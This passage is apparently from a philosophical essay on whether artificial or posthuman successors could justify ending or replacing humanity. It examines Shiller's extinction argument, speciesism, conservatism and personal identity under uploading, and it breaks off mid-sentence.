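### Childless ending and Handover compared

The table compares the two cases with ordinary human survival in good conditions. Here, the last people's projects in Childless ending count as failures when nobody continues them.

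| What matters | Childless ending | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Only suffering and early deaths | Not bad | Not bad |
| Future well-being | Very bad | Not bad, if the successors are as numerous and happy |
| The final value of Homo sapiens | Bad | Bad |
| The final value of a continuing culture | Bad | Not bad, if the successors inherit it |
| The last generations' projects | Bad for those generations | Not bad, if the successors carry them on |
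| Unfinished collective projects | Bad | Bad only for projects that humans must finish themselves |
| Avoiding the harm of existence, as Benatar sees it | Better than survival | Worse than Childless ending, if the successors suffer |

Equivalence theorists find nothing bad in either Handover or Childless ending, while people who value only the species think the loss is the same in both. Anyone who thinks Handover would be much less bad than Childless ending must care about something that beings other than humans could have or continue.

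## Whether better successors would justify ending humanity

If other beings can have or continue what makes humanity's survival worthwhile, they might also do it better than we can. If they did, Handover would be better than human survival, not just a smaller loss than Childless ending. Shiller argues that Handover to the right successors would be better, and that we should bring it about.

### Shiller's argument

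Step by step, the argument is:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They could design these minds to have significantly better lives than human beings have.
3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives would support better lives if they went to artificial beings.
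4. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could come to an end at comparatively low cost to the people then alive.
6. Therefore, once we can create such beings, we should arrange our own extinction in their favour.

Shiller's case for the second premise starts from evolution, which shaped our ancestors to survive, not to be happy. Our bodies decay, we want things we can't have, and we are often cruel to each other. A designer could leave all this out, or include exactly as much hardship as is good for someone, since some hardship may make a life better by giving us something to overcome. It is very unlikely that human beings already have the ideal amount.

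The fourth premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller derives it from the more widely accepted claim that we shouldn't do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, for example by warming the climate. Given the Non-Identity Problem, this has to mean that we shouldn't choose a future with worse-off people over one with better-off people. Shiller thinks it is then hard to deny that we should choose the better-off people even when that requires a small sacrifice from us.

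Someone might still distinguish between making the future worse and declining to improve it. Shiller doubts that we can make this distinction, because it requires a default course of history to measure from, and the future depends on us whatever we do. That seems right about energy policy but is less convincing about Handover, where the obvious default is that people go on having children. But even if improving the future is less urgent than not making it worse, we surely have some reason to improve it when doing so requires little sacrifice.

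The premise also requires less than the total view does. The choice between ten billion artificial beings and ten billion human beings is a Same Number Choice, like the one Parfit's second woman faces, so the premise doesn't require persons to be replaceable. Shiller's successors would take the place of children who haven't been conceived, not of anyone alive.

Shiller leaves open how strong our reason to replace ourselves is. We may do nothing wrong by keeping our species going, and people may have a right to have human children. Shiller concludes only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

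### Whether the argument could permit killing

Of the seven cases, the argument supports Handover. It might also support Conversion, if the converted beings lived as well as new ones would, but Shiller expects creating new beings to be easier than repairing humans. Shiller's ban on force and suicide rules out Killing and replacement, but the argument's premises might not.

Suppose eight billion people have an average of forty years left, and each year is worth 1 unit to the person who lives it. Together they have 320 billion units ahead of them. If someone killed them all at once, the resources they would have used could go to successors. If those resources supported the same number of years at 2 units each, the successors would gain 640 billion units. On the total view, the killing would therefore be better than Handover by 320 billion units.

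The fourth premise doesn't have this implication, because it applies only when our loss is comparatively low. Here, the living would lose half as much as the successors would gain. But suppose that most people refuse to stop having children, so that Handover will never happen. Killing everyone would then secure better lives throughout the future, not just for forty years. Over ten million years, eight billion successors would be better off than eight billion humans by 80,000 trillion units, which is 250,000 times what the victims would lose. If "comparatively low" means low compared with the benefit, the premise then seems to imply that killing everyone would be right.

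Shiller evidently means something stricter, because the argument requires that humanity could end "in relative comfort". This requirement solves the problem, but only by setting a limit on what we may do to living people that doesn't depend on how good the successors' lives would be. Without such a limit, anyone who accepts the fourth premise faces Knutsson's objection to utilitarians, that they must approve of killing everyone to make room for happier beings.

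### A duty to make way for posthumans

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, considers how genetic enhancement could lead to a similar conclusion. Repeated enhancement might turn our descendants into a new species with much better lives. If each posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human one, six billion posthumans would have more total well-being than ten billion humans. A traditional utilitarian might then think humanity has a duty to cause its own extinction.

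Rueda describes ending humanity for better successors as a self-sacrifice, perhaps the ultimate altruistic act. But he distinguishes extinction from mortality, because humanity can end as a collective agent without anyone dying early. It is therefore hard to say who makes the sacrifice. If the last humans live full and happy lives, none of them gives up much, so calling their extinction a sacrifice assumes that humanity can lose something that its members do not.

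Rueda doesn't accept the duty, and raises three objections to it:

- The replacement problem is that many people would refuse to take part. Humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, perhaps with new hierarchies or even violence between them.
- The objection from intergenerational justice is that the generations in between would pay for benefits that only posthumans enjoy. Those benefits might never come, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could end everything halfway.
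- The alignment problem is that we don't know what posthumans would value. We may be no better at imagining a good posthuman life than chimpanzees are at imagining a good human one.

The first two objections concern the transition. They give us good reason to doubt Shiller's fifth premise, that humanity could end with little harm to the living, but they don't show that Handover would be bad if it went as smoothly as the case stipulates. On Rueda's view, this isn't a serious weakness, because what we ought to do depends on what is feasible.

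The alignment problem also affects whether the successors' lives would be better than ours. Shiller could reply that designers would decide what the successors value, but that makes it too easy to create beings who live well by their own standards. For example, a machine might want only to count upwards and be overjoyed by each new number. Its life may be far better than ours if well-being is just pleasure, but it is probably much worse if well-being also requires love, knowledge or achievement. Shiller's second premise is more plausible if the successors would have all of these things, as Shiller assumes they could, but then their designers must know which things make a life good.

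Rueda also points out that posthumans might become dissatisfied and seek their own extinction in favour of "post-posthumans". The same could happen to Shiller's successors, because the fourth premise would give them a reason to disappear once they could design beings who lived significantly better. If there were always room for improvement, no kind of being would have good enough reason to continue existing. Someone who cares only about well-being might welcome this, but anyone else will suspect that the argument leaves something out.

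### Whether the successors would be conscious

Shiller considers it very reasonable to doubt the first premise, and especially to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created conscious minds. We can calculate how much this doubt matters if we assign numbers to the outcomes. Let a human future be worth 1, a future with conscious successors 2, and a future with unconscious successors 0. If p is the probability that the successors are conscious, the expected value of Handover is:

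2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

This is greater than 1 only if p is greater than 50%. More generally, if conscious successors are worth k times as much as humans, p must be greater than 1/k.

| Value of conscious successors, if humans are worth 1 | How likely consciousness must be |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | More than 80% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 10 | More than 10% |
| 100 | More than 1% |

The last row is hard to accept. Someone who predicts a good enough future for machines could recommend Handover while thinking it 98% likely to end human consciousness and put nothing in its place. Either we shouldn't simply multiply values by probabilities when so much is at stake, or we should be very suspicious of claims that successors would be a hundred times better.

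One could also question assigning unconscious successors a value of zero. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) considers the view that some goods, such as knowledge or excellence, don't depend on experience, so unconscious machines could have them. It then describes living extra years as a kind of sleepwalker who writes or plays chess brilliantly the whole time. Few of us would want those years. Even if unconscious successors were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the required probability would fall only from 50% to about 44%.

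Worse, the successors might be conscious and miserable. If there were a 10% chance of such a future and it were worth −2, the chance of happy, conscious successors would have to be more than 60% to compensate.

These sums assume that we have to choose once and for all. Suppose p is 60%. Handing over now then has an expected value of 1.2, which beats a human future. But if a thousand years of research would settle whether the successors would be conscious, we could wait and hand over only if they would be. We would then have a 60% chance of a future worth 2 and a 40% chance of keeping a human future worth 1, for an expected value of 1.6. If the future lasts a million years, a delay of a thousand years reduces this by less than 0.001. Waiting is much better than acting on a favourable guess, unless Shiller is right that we may never be able to find out.

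The calculation also changes if humanity is about to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should save them from extinction. But they suggest that a successor could preserve and pass on this value if, say, an incurable virus pushed humanity to the brink. The alternative to successors would then be worth 0, not 1, so even a small chance of happy, conscious ones would be worth taking, provided that misery was less likely than happiness. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* replies that the effort might do more good if it went into preventing the disaster, though it accepts that planning for failure is reasonable. Under this fallback, successors would be a reason to mourn humanity less, whereas Shiller's proposal treats them as a reason to end it.

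### Loyalty to human beings

Shiller compares our attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Bernard Williams defends this attachment in *The Human Prejudice*. He begins by arguing that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, because there is no such point of view. In his view, when we give human beings special weight, we can treat them as more important *to us* without thinking that they are more important than other creatures in some absolute sense.

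Critics often say that self-awareness or rationality is what really matters. Williams asks why these should matter if being human does not. If they matter because we value them, then we value humanity too. If they matter because a world with rational beings in it is simply better, the critics are relying on the point of view of the universe again.

Racists also appeal to who is "one of us", but Williams sees two differences. The first is that racists, when they have to justify themselves, usually claim falsely that the people they mistreat are less intelligent or less moral, while concern for human beings doesn't rest on any such claim. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are. Williams admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice. The second difference is that victims of racism can argue with their oppressors, but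 animals can't argue with us, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them.

Unlike chickens, artificial persons could argue with us. If they asked why their interests should count for less, replying that they aren't human would be much closer to the racist's answer than giving that reason for discounting a chicken's interests. So Williams's second difference doesn't help justify favoring humans over successors who already exist and have claims of their own.

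Williams imagines a similar case, in which benevolent, reasonable aliens arrive who are better than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asks whether opponents of "speciesism" would join the aliens on principle, rather than because resistance was hopeless. He thinks that people who resisted under the banner "Defend humanity" would be appealing to loyalty to their species, and that we already have this ethical idea, though we rarely need to spell it out.

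Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against two critics. Peter Singer replied that we should reject the tribal instinct and side with whoever is right. Singer would say the same even if a fair judge found that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater misery, though he considers this scenario far-fetched. Julian Savulescu argued that species membership is arbitrary, since it is only a matter of chromosomes or who can interbreed. If we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon, Savulescu thinks, we wouldn't much mind. Grau agrees that we wouldn't, but thinks this shows only that the biologist's concept of a species isn't what matters to us. Our everyday idea of a human being would include the silicon neighbours.

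This is a good reply to Savulescu, but it weakens the case against Handover. If silicon neighbours can be human in the everyday sense, perhaps silicon children whom people have raised and taught can be too. Loyalty to humanity would then give us no reason to prefer biological children to them.

We normally feel loyalty to people who exist. A father who can save only one child from a fire may save his own daughter, but his love for her doesn't give him a reason to have another child. Loyalty to a group can include wanting it to continue, as patriots often want their nation to outlive them, but this is a weaker reason than the need to protect its living members. Williams's aliens would interfere with people who are already alive, so someone might resist them for those people's sake without caring whether the species lasts.

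### Keeping what already exists

Another defence of humanity doesn't depend on its being ours. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, describes a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even if we could replace it with something more valuable. In his example, someone who would happily exchange a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso values its beauty but doesn't cherish the particular painting. Cohen adds that a thing can have personal value because of its relation to someone, and that we should accept some things as given.

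Cohen's bias could protect each living person, humanity as a whole, or both. The cases separate these possibilities.

| Case | Do others replace the living before their time? | Do other beings replace humanity? |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | No | Yes |
| Turnover | Yes | No |
| Killing and replacement | Yes | Yes |

Each person is clearly a particular valuable thing, so the bias counts against both cases that involve killing. It counts against Handover only if humanity is also a valuable thing in its own right, as Frick believes, and not just all the people there are. Smaller groups can also be valuable in their own right. If a village choir accepts no new singers and stops when its last members retire, no singer has lost a place in it. Someone who loved the choir might still regret its end, even if a better one starts in the next village.

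Nebel, in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations of the reason to preserve valuable things and favours the one he calls object-affecting conservatism. The name recalls person-affecting views and suggests asking how the valuable object itself fares. That question is easy to apply to persons, because being killed is bad for the person killed. It is much harder to say that extinction is bad for humanity if nobody dies early. On this version of the view, Cohen's bias seems to protect persons more securely than it protects humanity.

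Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason on people's attachments instead. We become attached to valuable things that are part of our lives, and losing them is painful. This gives us a reason to go slowly with Handover if it would distress the last humans. But the reason would mostly disappear if they came to love their artificial descendants and didn't mind being the last, and it can't outlast the people who feel the attachment. Someone who thinks humanity would be worth keeping even if nobody were attached to it needs Cohen's idea of particular value.

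However we explain the bias, it has limits. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls it "non-absolute". Suppose, crudely, that an existing thing counts 1.5 times as much as an equally good new one. We should then keep humanity if its successors would live 20% better, but not if they would live twice as well. A moderate bias would therefore be enough to reject modest versions of Shiller's argument, but not the version with a near-perfect utopia.

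But we could create better successors and still keep some humans. When Shiller considers whether humanity adds to the world's diversity, one of the replies is that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. Suppose the Earth can support ten billion beings, and that a successor's life is worth 2 units and a human's 1. Ten billion successors would have lives worth 20 billion units in total. Replacing 10,000 of them with humans would lower that total by only 10,000 units, or one part in two million, so even a weak reason to preserve humanity would outweigh the loss.

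Shiller also suggests that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of diversity. But a human child with a good life could hardly complain, since she could never have been one of the artificial beings. If humanity has any value of its own, Shiller's premises support making it much smaller rather than ending it.

### The public dispute over AI successors

People in the technology industry now argue about the same question. According to a Business Insider report quoted in the blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk in 2015 of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human.

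Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes Page's view that the outcome will almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free and don't try to stop or enslave them. The charge of speciesism makes most sense as a claim about how to treat such minds once they exist. Enslaving a conscious person because she is made of silicon would be gravely wrong. But that doesn't mean we should create so many artificial persons that they leave no room for human children, still less that they may kill us.

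The AI market researcher Daniel Faggella wants people to build a "worthy successor". In the definition Torres quotes, this is a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to control the government and determine the future of life. Such a transfer of power does not by itself imply extinction or killing, since everyone alive could survive it and go on having human children.

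Supporters of such successors often go further. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it better. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be fine if humans didn't survive, since AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. That might console someone who worries about human culture, but it offers nothing to a person about to be killed. The remark doesn't make clear whether anyone would be killed.

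The cosmologist Martin Rees, a guest on Faggella's podcast, is more clearly talking about the species. The Trajectory's *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside* summarises his view that the true tragedy would be to waste the chance of a more diverse and potent future, not to lose our species. As the title indicates, the successors would have to be conscious. His view, as summarised, is about what should come after us, so it fits Handover and does not support killing anyone.

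Torres calls all such views "pro-extinctionism", and complains that some of their supporters claim to oppose human extinction when they oppose only final extinction. The complaint is fair, because many listeners will assume that "humanity" means Homo sapiens. But Torres's label covers very different proposals. The article quotes Shiller's call to engineer our extinction without mentioning that Shiller rules out force and suicide. It also quotes the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says he would ultimately trade all of humanity for superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, if that were the only way to get them and a reliable one. Unlike Shiller's proposal, Yudkowsky's "sacrificing all of humanity" could well include killing people.

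Torres also cites the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he has met many people in AI who think it would be good to "wipe out people". Lanier says some of them consider it unethical to have human babies. Declining to have a baby harms nobody alive, unlike wiping out people, which means killing them.

*Should The Future Be Human?* separates these questions better than most contributions. It is more willing to accept AI successors if they are conscious, distinct individuals with some interest in art, science and philosophy, but holds that something would still be wrong if they took over by force. It argues that we should stop an alien fleet coming to kill us, however advanced the aliens were, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. This argument gives us a strong reason to resist Killing and replacement but no reason to resist Handover, and the post doesn't claim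 otherwise.

Vox's reply to Faggella is closer to Williams's. Vox argues that value is always value *to* someone, and that since we are valuable to ourselves, we needn't accept obliteration just because something more valuable could replace us. This is convincing as a defense of living people, but less so in Handover, where nobody obliterates anyone and the last humans may be glad of what comes after them. If they are glad, anyone who still objects to Handover must show that humanity is worth continuing for some reason other than its value to those last humans.

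## Whether a person survives being changed into something no longer human

In Handover, others replace the existing people, however fond those people are of their successors. In Conversion, the existing people and their successors may be the same individuals. If they are, Homo sapiens disappears without anyone dying. Otherwise, everyone alive dies during the change, and the successors who remember a human childhood mistakenly believe it was their own.

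Transhumanists hope that people will use technology to escape the limits of human biology, including death. Olson explains the appeal in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*: there is a limit to how much anyone can improve a human being's life, but an inorganic person would not suffer from exhaustion or disease. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, separates three questions: whether artificial parts could do everything a nervous system does, whether the result would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Conversion stipulates that the answer to the first two is yes, leaving only the question of identity.

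### Four theories of personal survival

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) concedes that this view is deeply unpopular but gives a simple argument for it. A human animal is sitting in your chair. It has a working brain, so presumably it thinks. Unless there are two thinkers in the chair, you are that animal. An organism can live with an artificial hip, and perhaps with some artificial neurons, but it can't exist after its biological life ends. So if animalism is true, you no longer exist once Conversion has left no living tissue.

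Animalism has awkward consequences in other cases. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and kept your old body alive, then according to animalism the person who woke up with your memories would be someone else, and you would be the animal left behind without a brain. Animalists can make this easier to accept by distinguishing survival from what is good for us. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) doubts that transferring information could move a human being into a computer, but also asks whether the procedure might serve our interests just as well.

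Other philosophers think a person survives as long as enough of the brain does. McMahan holds a view of this kind. On this view, a person wouldn't survive by having a copy built from a scan, because the brain isn't transferred to the copy. Gradually replacing neurons with artificial parts is harder to judge. A ship can keep sailing while its crew replaces every plank, and perhaps a brain can survive the replacement of every neuron. But if a brain has to consist of living tissue, the person stops existing at some point during the replacement, even if nobody notices.

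On the psychological theory, a person survives if someone in the future is psychologically continuous with her and nobody else is. Parfit thought that any cause of this continuity was enough. If so, people survive Conversion, and they could also survive a scan that destroyed the brain, if it produced only one copy. A theorist who requires the normal cause, a continuing brain, would count fewer cases as survival.

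Joseph Butler in the eighteenth century and Richard Swinburne in the twentieth thought that each person is, or has, something indivisible, such as a soul. Weir illustrates the appeal of this view with an operation that replaces half your brain with powerful circuits. You want to know whether you will be the one who wakes up, and it seems the answer must be yes or no. But we can know everything that happened in 1066 and still find no definite answer to whether England was the same nation afterwards, and nobody finds this mysterious.

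| Theory | Does the person survive gradual replacement? | Does the person survive a destructive scan and a single copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Animalism | No | No |
| Brain continuity | Only if a brain can survive the replacement of all its living tissue | No |
| Psychological continuity, with any cause | Yes | Yes |
| An indivisible self | Yes or no, but nobody can tell which | Yes or no, but nobody can tell which |

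### Gradual replacement and destructive scanning

Many people who would refuse to let a machine destroy their brain and build a copy would be less worried about changing a few neurons at a time. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Weir reports, tries to show that they would survive the gradual procedure:

1. Surgeons replace 1% of your brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. You survive this, since otherwise the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without anyone knowing.
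2. Each later step is effectively the same as the first, so you survive those too.
3. After a hundred steps your brain is entirely artificial, and you still exist.

Chalmers adds that consciousness would continue throughout, and that friends and relatives would find it very unnatural to believe the procedure was killing people. He then imagines speeding it up until it takes minutes, seconds or no time at all. If you survive the slow version, it seems you should survive the instantaneous one.

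Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries. It doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would preserve the brain's functions, but this supports Chalmers's argument only if preserving the functions preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove.

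The Lego example shows that surviving the first step doesn't guarantee surviving the hundredth, but it doesn't show that people would fail to survive with silicon brains. We know a Lego brain has failed because its owner can no longer think, whereas the patient with 90 silicon circuits is still talking about her childhood.

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object to Chalmers's other two points. A perfect replica would convince friends and relatives just as well, so their opinion is poor evidence that you survived. And there could be conscious experience at every moment even if the early experiences were yours and the later ones belonged to someone who had replaced you.

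Chalmers also gives an argument against survival. If a machine copied your mind while you were still alive, the copy would not be you, and destroying you afterwards wouldn't turn it into you. So if the machine destroys you in the process of making the copy, the copy isn't you either. Weir thinks this applies equally to gradual replacement, which also ends with a replica and no original. But that description fits scanning much better, because during gradual replacement the new circuits work together with the remaining neurons, and there is never a complete copy beside a complete original. Anyone who thinks that survival requires a continuing brain process therefore has a reason to prefer the gradual route. Animalists have no such reason, since the organism ends either way.

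### The division case

Some cases produce two later beings who could each be the original person. These cases are important, even though conversion into something nonhuman never produces one, because they test whether we should care about being the same person at all.

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) discusses an operation imagined by the philosopher David Wiggins. Surgeons divide your brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have your character and seem to remember your life. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so you would presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. Parfit asks how you could then fail to survive if both transplants succeed.

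Weir gives a version with computers, which assumes the psychological theory. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If a machine transfers your mind to Computer 1 and makes no other copy, the upload on Computer 1 is you.
2. If it also transfers your mind to Computer 2, the two uploads can't both be you. They would then have to be identical to each other, but they are two different people, who could meet or quarrel.
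3. Neither upload has a better claim than the other, so it can't be that just one of them is you.
4. Therefore neither is you, and you no longer exist.
5. But your relation to the upload on Computer 1 is the same, in itself, whether or not there is another upload on Computer 2.
6. If that relation gave you everything worth wanting when there was one upload, it still does when there are two.

You can have everything worth wanting in survival without anyone in the future being you, so identity isn't what matters. Parfit compares someone who regards division as death to someone who regards taking a drug that doubles his years of life as death. The only difference is that after division the extra years run concurrently. If you had forty years left and were divided into two uploads that each lived for forty, there would be eighty years of life, though nobody would live through all eighty.

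Someone who believes that the self is an indivisible soul can reject the third step, because the soul might go to one computer and not the other. An animalist rejects the first step. Parfit accepts that this isn't a mistake, and says his argument would need a different case for people who reject that step. One possible case is an animal that divides down the middle like an amoeba.

David Lewis tried to keep identity and psychological continuity together by arguing that two people were there all along, sharing a body and a mind until the division, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Both survive, so nobody loses anything. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit replies that a person can still die while someone psychologically continuous with them lives on. Suppose someone destroys Computer 2 soon after the transfer. On Lewis's account, the person who ended up on Computer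 2 has died, even though the upload on Computer 1 is still psychologically continuous with the mind that both people shared. Lewis conceded that in such a case we can reasonably want only that someone continuous with us should live on.

### What Parfit thinks matters

Parfit thinks that if identity doesn't matter, psychological connectedness and continuity do. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories and intentions, and comes in degrees. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of strong enough links.

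Suppose that someone in Conversion loses a tenth of her remaining links to her present self every decade. She still has 59% of them after fifty years, 35% after a century, and about 0.5% after five centuries. If keeping 90% over each decade is enough for continuity, she is as continuous with her present self after five centuries as she was after ten years, even though she has almost nothing in common with that self.

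Parfit suggests that psychological connectedness matters more than psychological continuity. He imagines beings who reproduce by dividing, and says that one of them would be as distant from a remote descendant as Parfit is from his own great-great-grandson. He also imagines beings whose bodies last forever while their minds slowly change. They could call themselves immortal, but he thinks it would be more informative for them to speak of earlier and later selves, and to use "I" only for the selves to which they are strongly connected.

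The change of material in Conversion therefore hardly matters to Parfit. If a woman's memories, plans and character are the same the day after her last neuron is replaced, she has lost almost nothing that she would have kept overnight had she stayed human. The danger is a transformation of her mind, whether by a sudden enhancement or by ten thousand years of ordinary experience. Parfit thinks it cannot be irrational for her to care less about a future self as her links to it weaken, though its interests remain just as much a part of her long-term self-interest.

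### Fear of death among people who deny a lasting self

Parfit hoped that giving up the belief in a deep, lasting self would make people less afraid of distant death. Buddhist philosophers have long made a similar claim. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested this claim by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics in India with four other groups: lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus in India, and Americans who were mostly Christian or nonreligious.

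The researchers first asked 520 people how connected they expected to be to themselves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They also asked them to rate their belief in a core self that never changes. A group of 1,585 people then filled out a questionnaire about fear of death, including four items about the destruction of the self. Finally, 1,181 people imagined having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep the dose or give it to a stranger, and the researchers varied how much longer it would let the stranger live, from a month or less to more than five years.

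| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) | Would keep the medicine in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus in India | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |

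The monastics denied a lasting self more firmly than any other group, and 95% of them said that this belief helped them cope with death. Yet they feared the self's destruction most and were the least willing to give up the medicine. The researchers also asked thirty Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist should respond, and the scholars' answers for this fear averaged only 2.23. The monastics' overall fear-of-death scores were similar to those of most other groups, and they believed in an afterlife no less than the other religious groups did.

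Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics' official belief hadn't displaced a more basic sense of self. We remember past experiences and imagine future ones from the inside, which makes them feel like our own whatever we believe about identity. The monastics may also have lost the ordinary belief in a self that passes from one life to the next, so that death threatens the only self they still feel they have. Buddhist tradition holds that argument can remove the philosophical kind of grasping at the self but only prolonged meditation can remove the innate kind, and none of the participants were long-term meditators.

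The monastics differed from the other groups in many ways besides this belief, so the results don't show that denying the self makes people more afraid. But they count against the prediction that accepting the doctrine is enough to make people less afraid. As *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* points out, an attitude could be rational without providing solace. Parfit may be right about what we should fear even if few people can stop fearing other things.

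### Weir's dilemma

Transhumanists are sure that survival matters. Nick Bostrom has argued that developing enhancements is morally urgent because 150,000 people die every day without them, and his "Letter from Utopia" is written as if from the reader's possible future self. But when transhumanists explain how someone could survive uploading, they usually say that a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, and that the pattern would continue.

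Weir argues that the claim that a person could survive uploading doesn't fit with the claim that her survival matters. If a person is just a pattern, she may well survive uploading, but Parfit's arguments suggest that her survival isn't what matters. Her survival would matter a great deal if she were something deeper, such as a soul, but nobody has good reason to think that her soul would follow her memories into a computer.

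Transhumanists could accept that we are patterns and still insist that survival matters. Ernest Sosa compares this to someone who loves cubes but doesn't care about six-sided solids with square faces. When she learns that they are the same thing, she should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Weir instead uses the example of someone who values amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. He can reasonably lose interest when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz.

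Which comparison is better depends on why we valued survival. Amethyst loses its value only for people who bought it for the magic. Steuwer (2020) reports in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that several philosophers who came to believe there is no soul or separate self found that persons mattered to them as much as before. Weir's comparison has little force for these philosophers because they had cared about people for their projects and relationships, not because they thought each of us had a soul.

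Mark Johnston defends a more modest version of this reply. He thinks identity normally matters, but that in bizarre cases such as division we can reasonably extend our self-concern to people who aren't us. Weir objects that transhumanists are proposing exactly these cases. That is true of making several uploads, but Conversion as stipulated never branches, so Johnston could say that identity still matters there. Weir's other objection applies even without branching. If survival depends on how much of the pattern continues, we have to decide how much is enough, and it is strange for life or death to depend on a partly arbitrary decision.

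Alternatively, transhumanists could accept that there is a deeper self and argue that it would survive. Chalmers's argument is the obvious one to use, but Weir thinks it fails for the reasons already given. He doubts that even a superintelligent AI could tell whether the deeper self would survive, because on this view no amount of information about brains and psychology determines who someone is. Unlike religious believers, who can rely on God to get them to the next world, transhumanists have only technology, so Weir advises them to keep their enhancements moderate.

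Someone unsure whether they would survive conversion might still gamble on it. Suppose a healthy woman has forty good years left as a human, and would have a thousand if she survived conversion. Converting gives her more expected years if her chance of surviving is above 4%. A man with a week to live has even less to lose. But on the view that we are indivisible selves, there seems to be no evidence from which to estimate that chance, so a confident estimate of 4% would be as unfounded as one of 90%.

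The remaining option is to want Conversion for some reason other than our own survival. Bostrom once suggested that we might be satisfied if parts of ourselves flourished, even if we no longer counted as the same person. Weir replies that he and many others have little interest in leaving behind digital replicas who aren't them, and that he would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. Those who value psychological continuity should prefer enhancements that alter their minds as little as possible. Either way, transhumanism becomes less radical and less appealing.

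This option also makes Conversion similar to Handover. If the aim is for happy and capable beings to exist, new artificial people would serve it as well as converted ones, and Shiller expects them to be easier to create. If the aim is to pass on our projects, successors who learned from us could carry on many of them. Unlike new artificial people, though, each converted being would remember one person's life from the inside and love the people that person loved. Someone who wants her own marriage to continue therefore has a reason to prefer Conversion to Handover.

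But for anyone who thinks that conversion ends a life and that this matters, Handover has an advantage over conversion. Suppose a woman converts at 40 and would otherwise have lived to 80. If animalism is true and the deprivation account is the right measure of her loss, she loses forty years that she would have lived in Handover, however much her replacement enjoys them. Conversion is then more like Killing and replacement, though peaceful. It would be closer to Handover only if people waited to convert until they were about to die anyway.

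### Surviving but losing what one values

Even a person who would certainly survive the change may have reason to refuse it. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar rejects radical enhancement but not all enhancement. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, notes that Agar had earlier defended technologies that let parents enrich their future children's life plans.

Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, discusses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the victims keep all their personal memories but have the aliens' values and identify with them completely, so they wouldn't complain afterwards. If they have still suffered a disaster, we can't judge a transformation just by asking the transformed person whether she is glad of it.

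The philosopher John Danaher suggested that radical enhancement would look much wiser if it were the only way to avoid death. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar replies that this depends on what radical enhancement threatens. If becoming posthuman destroys the person, it can't save her from death. But if it threatens only her values, Danaher has a point, because someone might reasonably prefer living with strange values to dying.

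Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, is more optimistic. He defines a posthuman as a being whose health, intellect or emotional capacities greatly exceed anything a present human could attain without new technology, so a posthuman could still be biological. He agrees that an ordinary man called Bloggs might not benefit from turning into Joseph Haydn, even if Haydn had the better life, because Bloggs would have to lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality. But becoming posthuman needn't be like that. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest under these conditions:

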